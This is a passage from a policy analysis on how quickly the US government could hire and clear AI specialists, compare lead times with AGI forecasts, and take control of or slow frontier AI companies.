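The study found that even these expedited routes routinely take three to six months. That range fits the first route best, because the agency has to negotiate an agreement with each person's employer. The estimate for Schedule A is shorter, and one expert told the researchers that another route, direct hiring, had in rare cases produced an offer within several days. The law therefore allows somewhat faster hiring, but the study found that hiring teams were often understaffed and knew too little about AI to judge candidates quickly.

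Clearances take longer. According to the study, a Secret clearance takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to "sensitive compartmented information", a restricted category of intelligence, takes at least six months and often a year or more. The official figure of 205 days is near the bottom of that range, which is plausible because access to compartmented information requires a further review.

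An interim clearance can save several months. One interviewee said the Defense Department had recently cut the wait for an interim clearance to days or weeks. But some agencies restrict people with interim clearances so heavily that they can do little useful work. Transferring a clearance within the Defense Department takes about two days, but the study found that employees moving between agencies might wait weeks or months for the new agency to accept theirs.

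### Citizenship, shares and pay

Only US citizens can get a clearance, although the government can sometimes give others limited access. According to the study, most people with AI doctorates in the United States were born abroad, so much of the country's best talent could not help in a classified emergency. This somewhat overstates the problem, because some of them have become citizens. Still, many researchers at the leading companies are foreign nationals, and a government that took over one of these companies might have to keep some of its most important employees away from classified parts of their own project.

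Agencies also often disqualify applicants who used illegal drugs in the year before applying, and this includes marijuana even where state law permits it. Standards vary, so one agency might accept an applicant whom another would reject.

Shares are a harder problem for people who work at AI companies. An official who holds stock in an AI company could profit from decisions about it, so conflict-of-interest rules may require the official to sell the shares or stay out of those decisions. Few people would give up a large holding for a few weeks of public service. The study suggests hiring AI company staff as "special government employees", who serve no more than 130 days a year. They can keep receiving pay from their usual employer, and some of the conflict rules are looser for them. This does not solve the problem for a permanent agency, because its staff would work far more than 130 days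 a year.

The study reports that top researchers at frontier companies can earn seven or eight figures a year, while a government appointment as an expert or consultant paid at most about $163,000 in 2025. A little-used provision of the Defense Production Act allows slightly more than $200,000.

Employers may not want to lend people either. In a crisis, a company whose model was involved would most need its security researchers when the government asked for them.

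### The study's recommendations

The study makes six recommendations. Agencies should list the AI security specialists they already have. They should arrange contracts in advance, with experts on standby who are paid only for the hours they work. Congress or OPM should create a hiring authority that covers people at private companies. Agencies should also clear AI specialists faster, apply consistent rules on past drug use, and hire recruiters who understand the field.

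The sixth and most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. Its members would keep their normal jobs but get clearances in advance and train together, perhaps twice a year, so that the government could call them up immediately. According to the study, this is the only one of the six proposals that might be enough by itself. Several researchers at frontier companies said they would be less willing to join if DHS ran it.

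A similar reserve failed during the Cold War. The National Defense Executive Reserve was supposed to supply the government with business executives in an emergency. It existed for decades, but the government never called its members up. A 1983 government review found that it had few members, little money and inconsistent training.

### What the government has tried since

President Trump ordered a reserve of this kind seven months after the study appeared. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave OPM 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. OPM could meet that deadline without recruiting anyone. The memorandum does not specify how many people the reserve should have, when they should get clearances, who would pay them or what they should do about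 their shares, and these details would determine whether the reserve saved any time. The memorandum also directs agencies to use their special hiring and pay authorities for AI specialists, but it does not create new ones.

Other programmes focus on younger people. OPM launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring in about 1,000 technologists, mainly early in their careers, for two years. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a "War Force" of young recruits who will also serve for two years (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). In August OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and set a goal for at least 33% of outside hires to be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing*).

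These schemes could help agencies use AI, but they would do less to relieve the shortage of people who have built or tested frontier models. A two-year term is also short when clearances are slow. A recruit who waited 205 days for a clearance after starting work would lose more than a quarter of the term.

Fellowships, including those meant to place experts quickly, can reduce the problem of pay. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or nonprofit, but not a company, can keep paying someone who works for the government, and philanthropic donors can cover the cost. Fellows who need to see classified information still need a clearance.

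CISA's loss of about a third of its staff was part of a wider loss of experienced people across the government. At 22 large agencies, nearly 378,000 people left in 2025 and about 127,000 joined, according to beSpacific's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes*. The administration had restricted hiring, though GAO's *Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) notes that it allowed exemptions for national security posts.

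Newhouse (2026) reports in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* that by June 2026 OPM was promoting job sites for students, shared job advertisements and technology recruiting programmes, all of which the Biden administration had also used. The earlier efforts had mixed results. DHS hired roughly 50 people for an "AI Corps" in 2024, but the surge study found that some had since resigned or accepted the new administration's offer to leave.

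### Two hundred specialists

Suppose Congress creates a body that needs 200 AI specialists with Top Secret clearances. Suppose also that all 200 are US citizens without clearances, that the body recruits them in a single round, that everyone accepts and passes the checks, and that each step takes every person the average time. The timeline below starts on the day the body has legal authority and money, and ends when the last specialist begins classified work.

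| Step | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Senate confirms the head | 90 | Roughly midway between NASA's 6 days and the AEC's 163 |
| Hiring | 101 | Federal figure for the 2024 financial year |
| Conflict-of-interest review | 30 | An assumption, and probably low for people with company shares |
| Top Secret clearance | 205 | Government-wide figure for all three stages |
| Equipment and access | 21 | The "few weeks" in the surge study |

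If each step waits for the previous one, the last specialist starts on day 447, almost 15 months after the count began. Clearance, the longest step, takes almost half of that time. The federal hiring figure may already include some vetting or first-day preparation, in which case the total counts a few weeks twice.

Overlapping the steps saves four months. An acting head starts recruiting while the Senate considers the nominee, and ethics officials do their review during the background investigation. The last specialist then starts on day 327, after 101 days of hiring, 205 of clearance and 21 of preparation. Clearance still determines the finish date, and faster confirmation would not change it because the nominee is in post before the hiring is finished.

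In the third version, the body also uses interim clearances and contractors. Suppose an interim clearance takes 45 days, the council's target for preliminary decisions on most high-risk posts by the end of the 2028 financial year. Suppose also that 80 of the 200 specialists work for contractors and already have clearances. If a suitable contract already exists, the body needs 60 days to order their services, 30 to get their clearances accepted and 21 to prepare, so they start on day 111. The other 120 start on day 167.

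| Version | Last specialist starts | What sets the finish date |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | Day 447 | Every step, with clearance the longest |
| Overlapping steps | Day 327 | Clearance, after hiring |
| Interim clearances and contractors | Day 167 | Hiring |

The third date depends on several things going well. The 120 employees would not have full clearances until day 306, and before then the body might not be able to show them its most sensitive material. The contractors would arrive eight weeks before the employees, although federal rules require an agency to have its own staff who can evaluate contractors' work. If the body had to arrange a new contract first, which might take 180 days, the contractors would not start until day 291, and their start date would then determine the finish date.

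The government could probably speed up the clearances. Two hundred cases are only slightly more than 0.1% of DCSA's backlog, so moving them to the front would hardly delay anyone else. They would cost about $1 million in total, since the usual starting price for a first Top Secret clearance is slightly more than $5,000.

The least realistic assumption is that the new body could find 200 suitable people in one round. TSA could hire thousands of screeners a week because many people could learn the job quickly, but the Cyber Mission Force, which needed specialists, took years to fill its teams. If the new body recruited 50 people a year, about what DHS managed for its AI Corps in 2024, it would need four years to find 200. The last of them would start on about day 1,686 with ordinary clearances, or about day 1,526 with interim ones. Interim clearances would therefore save 160 days, less than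 a tenth of the total.

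## How the lead times compare with forecasts of AGI

The time the bodies in the table below took to open varied much less than the time they took to become able to do their jobs, which ranged from 11 months for Operation Warp Speed to perhaps ten years for DHS. The table gives all figures in days from the trigger, and "about" marks those converted from months.

| Body and trigger | Legal authority | Opening day | Working capability | Transferred staff on opening day |
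|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, Hiroshima | 360 | 513 | About 970, tests of new bomb designs | Nearly all |
| ARPA, Sputnik | 126 | 126 | Unclear for its space work | Few |
| NASA, Sputnik | 298 | 362 | 1,309, first American in space | Nearly all |
| TSA, September 11 attacks | 69 | In stages during 2002 | 476, hiring finished | Almost none |
| DHS, September 11 attacks | 440 | 536 | Between 2,027 and about 3,650 | Nearly all |
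| Director of National Intelligence, 9/11 Commission's report | About 150 | About 270 | About 1,200, first full budget | Some, on loan |
| Cyber Command, Gates's directive | 0 | About 330 | About 3,250, all teams complete | The armed services supplied the teams later |
| Space Force, Trump's order | About 550 | About 550 | About 550 for running satellites; not yet for its wider job | Nearly all |
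| Operation Warp Speed, first US cases | No new statute | About 120 | About 330, first authorised vaccines | Few; contractors did most of the work |

A larger share of transferred staff did not reliably shorten the last stage. The AEC, NASA and DHS opened with nearly all the staff they needed for their existing work, but each took longer to reach working capability than TSA, which started with 12 people. The table excludes the AI bodies created since 2023 because no single event prompted the first ones.

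### If the trigger came on 6 December 2026

Applying the same lead times to a trigger on 6 December 2026 gives these dates:

| Pace | Opening day | Working capability |
|---|---|---|
| ARPA | 11 April 2027 | Unclear |
| NASA | 3 December 2027 | July 2030 |
| TSA | In stages | 26 March 2028 |
| AEC | 2 May 2028 | August 2029 |
| DHS | 25 May 2028 | June 2032 at the earliest |
| GAO's five to seven years | Not applicable | December 2031 to December 2033, for a complete transformation |
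| Cyber Command | November 2027 | November 2035 |

GAO's five to seven years normally start when a merger begins, so counting them from the trigger makes those dates too early. The AEC and NASA dates for working capability also depend on the new body inheriting something comparable to the Manhattan District or NACA.

### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025. The group defines AGI as AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost every kind of intellectual work. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists two members' median forecasts over time, where the median is the date by which the member thought AGI had a 50% chance of existing. In January 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2027 and Eli Lifland's was 2038. Two years later,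 Kokotajlo's was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035, after falling to 2031 in between.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, then moved both AGI medians about a year and a half closer, mainly because AI had improved at long programming tasks faster than expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made only small changes. They were forecasting a milestone that comes before AGI, an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. Their medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, and Lifland gave an 80% chance of it arriving between June 2027 and October 2070.

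The largest jump came on 10 November. METR, which evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under even the most aggressive of their August models, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%.

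All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AGI, by their definition, will arrive before 2028. They published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

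The step from superhuman AI research to AGI is the weakest part of this forecast. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied only how far AI is automating AI research. AI may need data that takes time to collect before it becomes expert in other fields, and METR's findings don't show how long that would take. Tadepalli takes METR's evidence seriously, having largely confirmed its findings in an earlier article.

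The forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines many volunteers' predictions, has also moved both later and earlier. In early 2025, the median answer to its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. By February 2026 it was 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In the second half of 2026 it was 8 November 2030, with a 25% chance of AGI by late March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036.

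These dates use an odd definition of AGI. One of its four conditions involves a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell the system from a person, according to a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Another tests robotic skills. 80,000 Hours notes that slow progress in robotics could keep AI from meeting this definition until long after it can do most remote jobs, but that a system could also meet the definition without being able to do those jobs or contribute new scientific ideas.

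The site's forecasts are also not fully consistent with each other. Its forecasters expect a less demanding "weakly general" AI in September 2027 and the first superintelligent AI about 28 months later, around January 2030. That is ten months before their median date for general AI. Different groups answered the questions, and adding medians is only approximate, but a gap of a few months between two Metaculus dates means very little.

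The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast more abruptly. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. His main reason was how fast AI had gone from failing school competitions to solving a famous open problem in mathematics. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, because researchers can test many ideas and keep whatever works.

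Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait, with a median forecast of 2040 for full automation (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research when the supply of computing power and data stays roughly fixed. Erdil puts the chance of such a runaway process in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

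A broader panel expects an even longer wait. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it comes by then, a median year of 2050. For superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, the median year is 2047.

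| Forecaster | What they forecast | Earlier median | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2027 in January 2024; December 2030 in January 2026 | The group gives 35–65% before 2028 |
| Lifland | The same | 2038 in January 2024; January 2035 in January 2026 | The same |
| Metaculus | A four-part test, including robotics | April 2030 in early 2025; 2033 in February 2026 | November 2030 |
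| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | At least most of a decade away, earlier in 2026 | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | | 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than 90% of professionals at most non-physical tasks | | 2050, if before 2100 |

Recent experience favours the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. In the institute's own survey, for example, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of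 Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours.

But accurate short-term forecasts about software do not establish when AI will match experts in every field. Forecasts of AGI are also unstable. In less than two years, Metaculus's median moved about three years later and then more than two years earlier. A government that used it to plan an agency could see the expected date of AGI move by more than the time needed to open the agency.

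### Forecasts of a government project

Metaculus forecasters also predict when a government project towards AGI on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes will start. In October 2025 the median answer to Anthony's *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020) was 22 November 2027, more than five years before the site's median date for AGI at about that time. By the second half of 2026 the median start date was later, at 19 February 2028, and the median date for AGI was earlier, which left less than 33 months between them.

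That is twice as long as the AEC took to open, but about the same as the 32 months it took to reach working capability. A project would also start after the trigger, so some of the lead time should already have passed by then. But fewer than 100 people answered this question, and they gave a 25% chance that a project will start after July 2033 or not at all. A similar number of people gave only an 11% chance that a government project will produce the first AGI.

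### The odds of being in time

A simple model converts a forecast into the odds that a new body arrives before AGI. It assumes that the trigger happens now and that AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year if it has not arrived already. The chance that AGI has still not arrived then halves every time the median wait passes. With a median of two years, it is 50% after two years and 25% after four. If L is the lead time and M is the median wait, both in years:

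Chance that the body is in time = 2^(−L/M)

The AEC took 513 days, or 1.4 years, to open. With a two-year median, the exponent is −0.7 and the chance is 61%. The table applies the same calculation to other lead times.

| Lead time | 1-year median | 2-year median | 4-year median | 14-year median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA to opening day, 0.3 years | 79% | 89% | 94% | 98% |
| NASA to opening day, 1.0 years | 50% | 71% | 84% | 95% |
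| AEC to opening day, 1.4 years | 38% | 61% | 78% | 93% |
| AEC to working capability, 2.7 years | 16% | 40% | 63% | 88% |
| NASA to working capability, 3.6 years | 8% | 29% | 54% | 84% |
| GAO's upper figure, 7 years | 1% | 9% | 30% | 71% |

The one-year column is close to the middle of the AI Futures Project's latest range, and the four-year column is close to Metaculus's forecast. Erdil's forecast of 2040 gives about 14 years. The two-year column fits the view, held by Kokotajlo, that AI better than any human expert is at least as likely as not to arrive before 2029. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year, unless development slows. If the chance were one in three every year, the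 median would be 1.7 years, which is also close to the two-year column.

Metaculus forecasts provide a rough check on the model because they include the spread of dates as well as the median. Forecasters give a 25% chance of AGI by 26 March 2028, about five weeks before an agency created at the AEC's pace would open. This implies a chance of just under 75% that the agency would open first, compared with 78% in the model.

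Someone unsure which forecast to believe can average the probabilities they imply. Giving equal weight to the forecasts with medians of two and 14 years gives a 77% chance that an agency created as quickly as the AEC would open before AGI arrives, and a 40% chance that a seven-year transformation would finish before then. Using the average median of eight years instead would give 89% and 55%, which is too optimistic because that median implies too little chance of AGI arriving very soon.

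The odds depend about as much on the choice of stage as on the choice of historical agency. If the median forecast for AGI is two years away, using the time the AEC took to open instead of NASA's lowers the odds by ten percentage points. Using the time the AEC took to become able to do its main job lowers them by another 21.

Delay before the trigger matters as much as delay after it. If a year passed before anything prompted the government to act, and it then matched the AEC's pace, it would need 2.4 years in all, and the chance of opening in time would fall from 61% to about 43%. Under a forecast with a 14-year median, the same delay would lower the chance only from 93% to 89%. People who expect AGI soon therefore have much more reason to want officials to agree on triggers in advance.

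In the model, faster security clearances also raise the chance that the new body has all 200 specialists at work before AGI. Suppose the median time to AGI is two years and the body hires everyone in a single round. If faster clearances bring the last specialist's start forward from day 327 to day 167, counted from the day the body has legal authority and money, the chance rises from 73% to 85%. If the body can recruit only 50 specialists a year, saving the same 160 days raises the chance from 20% to just under 24%.

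### Why the odds could be wrong

The model's biggest omission is that the trigger may be a sign that AGI is near. A government is more likely to act after AI does something alarming, and AI is more likely to do something alarming when it is close to AGI. Suppose officials think the median wait for AGI is four years, which would give an agency set up at the AEC's pace a 78% chance of opening in time. If the event that prompts them to act also shows that the median wait is one year, the chance is only 38%.

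Some proposed triggers would almost certainly cause this problem. One of the two that the RAND study suggested was AI automating more than half of AI research, and the AI Futures Project expects AGI fairly soon after AI can do all of it. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Leading work is not the same as automating it, but AI might reach the RAND threshold soon, and a government that waited until then would have little time left before AGI. A false alarm would instead lead a government to create a body well before it was needed. Sputnik was partly a false alarm, since it frightened Americans into action years before anyone could send people to the Moon.

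A constant yearly chance is also doubtful, because people who expect AI to speed up its own development think the chance grows each year. If it started at zero and rose steadily, the formula would be 2^(−(L/M)²). With a two-year median, the AEC's chance of opening in time would rise from 61% to 71%, but a seven-year transformation would have almost no chance of finishing in time. The constant model may therefore understate the chance of opening an agency in time and overstate the chance of completing a long reorganisation.

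An agency meant to supervise the development of AGI might also have to be ready well before AGI arrives, because progress could speed up sharply once AI can do AI research without people. One of the AI Futures Project's models, restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate, gives a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Even a body created at ARPA's pace would open two months after that. The project's simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, so a body created at NASA's pace would have roughly even odds of opening first.

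Finally, most of the short forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and the AI Futures Project and Christiano both state this assumption. If governments or companies paused development after the trigger, the median wait would lengthen, and every figure in the table would be too low. A pause of 513 days, the time the AEC took to open, would give an agency created at the same pace time to open, but would not cover the further 15 months the AEC took to test better bombs.

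## Whether slow institution-building would keep the state from taking control of AGI

The long lead times of past institutions support an argument that a private company will beat the government to AGI:

1. A state cannot take control of AGI without an organisation that can understand, secure and direct the work.
2. Building that organisation takes longer than the warning time.
3. A private company will therefore develop AGI before the state controls it.

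Winter and Bullock largely accept that building institutions takes a long time, but they treat this as a reason to start early. They also assume that some government oversight of such a militarily important technology is inevitable. Forethought's view that the state could simply use force challenges the claim that control needs a specialised organisation. Leopold Aschenbrenner rejects the conclusion that slow institution-building would keep the state from taking control. In *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that a government AGI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028.

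### What existing agencies can do

A government may not need a new organisation if it only wants to stop a company. The Commerce Department used an existing law to take two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026. Officials can also start informally by asking companies to keep them up to date on their research. Companies have good reasons to agree, because the government buys their products, controls their exports and can take them to court. If AGI began to look close, officials could ask for more. But companies sometimes refuse, as Anthropic did when it rejected the Pentagon's terms in February.

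The government has many tools between asking a company for information and owning it, which is why some people expect "soft nationalization" instead of an outright seizure. The table gives five examples, roughly in order of how much expertise they require.

| Tool | Precedent | Whom the government would need |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a company from supplying certain customers | The June 2026 order against Anthropic | Existing export-control officials |
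| Station inspectors permanently inside each company | Resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants | Perhaps a few dozen people who understand frontier research |
| Approve large training runs in advance | Approval of new drugs | Testers, and agreed standards for what is safe |
| Appoint a company's directors or executives | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies, in 2008 | Managers who can judge what the researchers tell them |
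| Run the research | The Manhattan District | Hundreds of leading researchers and engineers |

Existing agencies could issue the first kind of order within weeks, but some of these orders would be hard to enforce. Anyone can see whether a model is on sale, but to enforce an order to stop training more powerful models, the government would need people who could tell what a company was running in its own data centres. Even a ban on training would therefore need inspectors, though far fewer people than a laboratory would.

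The government may not want to stop the research, because many officials worry that China would continue. A government with that worry would want American research to go on under its direction, and would need people who could decide which experiments should get scarce computing power and whether a safety problem was serious enough to delay the next model. The claim that control needs a specialised organisation is therefore mostly right for a state that wants to have AGI itself, although it is mostly wrong for one that only wants to keep AGI out of private hands.

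The government is better prepared for security than for any other part of the job. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, and warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could protect its work from a determined Chinese effort without help from US intelligence agencies. Those agencies have decades of experience protecting secrets, but they would still need the company's engineers to show them where its systems were weak. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

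### Could a laboratory change hands whole?

The quickest way to get the specialists would be to transfer an AI company's staff all at once, as the government did with NACA's staff when it created NASA. But NACA's employees were already civil servants, and their work hardly changed at first. Situational Awareness describes a much more disruptive transfer, in which a few hundred researchers move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

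Aschenbrenner expects an arrangement like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a merger that the companies accept more or less voluntarily. He does not think the researchers would have to become government employees. Contracting has worked before, at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the Manhattan District's plants. A contract could also let researchers keep their salaries, which the civil service could not match.

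Caleb Watney, who runs public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, notes in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that the government has no way to quickly vet and clear the foreign-born researchers who founded and staff many of the AI companies. In the Second World War, Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and other commanders decided for themselves whom to trust, and a president might allow something similar in an emergency. That would be faster, but it would make it easier for a spy to get in.

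Researchers could also leave, as most of the famous scientists at Los Alamos did when the war ended. AI researchers would have more reason to go, since many are rich and competing companies would want to hire them. Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). So if the government took over one company and its researchers left for another, the second company might well develop AGI first.

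If the government took over all the leading companies together, their researchers would have fewer other places to work, at least within the United States. But the government would have to bargain with several boards, their investors and their largest customers at the same time. The Army took a year and a half to give up von Braun's team to NASA, even though both were part of the same government.

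The loss of staff would matter less if AI was already doing most of the research. Aschenbrenner expects AI to be doing most of the laboratory employees' work by the time superintelligence arrives. A government that acted that late might mainly need the data centres and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. But the government would depend on a system it had not built, and the staff who had just resigned might be the people best able to check it.

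### Whether governments wake up suddenly

Aschenbrenner's main precedent is the spring of 2020. He recalls that almost nobody took Covid seriously in late February. Within weeks the whole country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than 10% of GDP. He expects the government to react to AI in the same way, appearing indifferent for a long time and then responding on a very large scale once officials see that AGI is close.

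The response to Covid is good evidence that Congress can spend money quickly and that officials can issue drastic orders, but weaker evidence about how quickly the government can build organisations. Operation Warp Speed was quick because companies were already developing vaccines, and an AGI project would have a similar advantage. But Warp Speed left the companies in charge of their vaccines, whereas a takeover would put the state in charge of AGI.

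Aschenbrenner admits that the Second World War is a mixed precedent. The physicist Leo Szilard, who drafted Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, believed that slow officials had delayed the atomic bomb by at least a year. The American uranium committee ignored a British report for months after the British had concluded that a bomb was inevitable. The Army set up the Manhattan District 34 months after Einstein's letter, which makes the government look slow, but it looks quick if the count starts when most of the relevant scientists agreed that a bomb was possible.

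Watney also expects long periods in which little happens, followed by sudden bursts of legislation. NASA and ARPA fit this pattern well, because the government opened both within a year of Sputnik. So do the biosecurity laws that Congress passed soon after the anthrax attacks of 2001. DHS fits less well, because Bush waited almost nine months after the September 11 attacks to propose it.

The events of 2026 are a partial test of Aschenbrenner's forecast. He predicted that frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own, would help convince Washington. Mythos and the hacking incidents that followed were close to what he had in mind. The government did respond. Liu (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, points out that the June executive order created the first federal framework for reviewing frontier models, under an administration that had promised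 to reduce oversight. But both the framework and the companies' later commitments are voluntary.

A national project seemed much further away. Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by 21 May 2026 the companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. The government had even loosened export controls. It did nothing on that scale in the following six months either. But a federal advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Aschenbrenner's deadline runs to 2028, so he could still be right.

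Even if he is, the project might start too late. Aschenbrenner thinks the government would badly need "a couple years" before an intelligence explosion to tighten security, prepare officials and get a merged laboratory working. That is close to the 32 months the AEC took to reach working capability after Hiroshima. If the government starts the project in 2028, and AI is already speeding up its own development by then, it will not have that long.

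### Building capacity before the need is proven

Winter and Bullock's essay *Radical Optionality* recommends building regulatory capacity now and postponing most rules on AI. It assumes there is a real chance that within ten years AI will cause a transition at least as important as the industrial revolution, and that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it. It also assumes that such AI will require some government oversight because of its military uses, and that the government will need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

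The proposal is radical mainly in how much it would let governments spend. Winter and Bullock argue that almost any cost to taxpayers is worth paying, even for a measure with only a 5% chance of helping society through such a large change. They want to keep the burden on companies very low. For example, they estimate that a reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months.

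They also want Congress to let agencies update technical definitions, which would avoid the delay of passing a new law each time. A Californian bill, SB 1047, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If SB 1047 had become law, changing the threshold would have required another bill. Similar delays could occur in Washington, where Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

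A useful testing office would be cheap by government standards. Watney estimates that CAISI could carry out its part of the administration's AI plan for about $84 million a year, though that is more than eight times its maximum budget for 2026. According to Bullock (2026), Britain gives its institute about ten times as much as CAISI gets, despite having a much smaller economy.

Some people think this strategy is already out of date. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that measures to preserve options were the best available in 2023 and 2024, when nobody could say exactly what form the risks would take. After Mythos, he wants compulsory testing by outsiders and a government power to block dangerous models. Winter and Bullock could reply that an agency needs the same specialists for either policy. But if Amodei is right about the danger, a government that spends the next few years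 only preparing will use its powers too late.

Libertarians have the opposite worry, that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock concedes that nobody can promise it won't. Partly for this reason, Winter and Bullock do not recommend wider emergency powers. They think the government abused its existing ones in its contract dispute with Anthropic, but they accept that a president might need to take the same actions quickly in a real emergency.

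On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. One reader of Bullock's article argued that this makes it very hard to build up expert staff who are free from political pressure. Another reader pointed out that a government that has the capacity to act must still decide when to use it. Agreeing in advance on what would trigger action would help, but only if the president at the time accepted those triggers.

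Early preparation's biggest weakness is that the government can easily let it decay, as it did with CISA's staff and the Cold War reserve of business executives. Watney warns that one administration may dismantle what another has built, and recommends seeking support from both parties. Watney also suggests building technical institutions outside government, where they can grow faster, and attaching them to the bureaucracy later if necessary.

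Building a new agency from an existing organisation is an attractive suggestion because NACA gave NASA a head start. METR is a candidate, since it has been assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices under an agreement made in October. Such an organisation could provide a new regulator's first inspectors, but not the much larger staff that the government would need to run AGI research. Its employees also might not want to work for the government.

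### Slowing the companies down

Delaying AGI would lengthen the warning time, and might be easier than shortening the lead time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a possible federal law that would require companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and, more generally, how fast the leading companies could advance. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

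The limit on self-improvement would be a waiting period after a company finishes a new frontier model, during which it could not use the model to help build better ones. The Straits Times reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself and may extend this later. Anthropic also postponed the start of its next big training run by at least six weeks, from November to January.

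A wait would limit how many generations of AI could help build their successors in a year, however quickly the companies could train them. The table shows these limits and the most time the waits could add if AGI were three generations away.

| Wait after each model | Most generations in a year | Most time added over three generations | A body that opened in about that time or less |
|---|---|---|---|
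| 14 days | 26 | 42 days | White House Office of Homeland Security, 27 days |
| 60 days | 6 | 180 days | ARPA, 126 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 270 days | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, about 270 days |

Even the 90-day wait would not cover the 362 days that NASA took to open, or the 327 days that a new body might need to hire and clear 200 specialists. The gain would probably be smaller than the table shows, because researchers could keep using older models during each wait. But the wait would help most in the most dangerous case, when each new model could otherwise start improving the next one immediately.

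Anthropic's delay would add little warning time unless the other leading companies also observed it, because a competitor could overtake Anthropic within months. The day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind attributed the latest advance in its Gemini models to self-improvement, Constantin reports. A law could bind every American company, but Congress could take longer to pass it than the delay would last.

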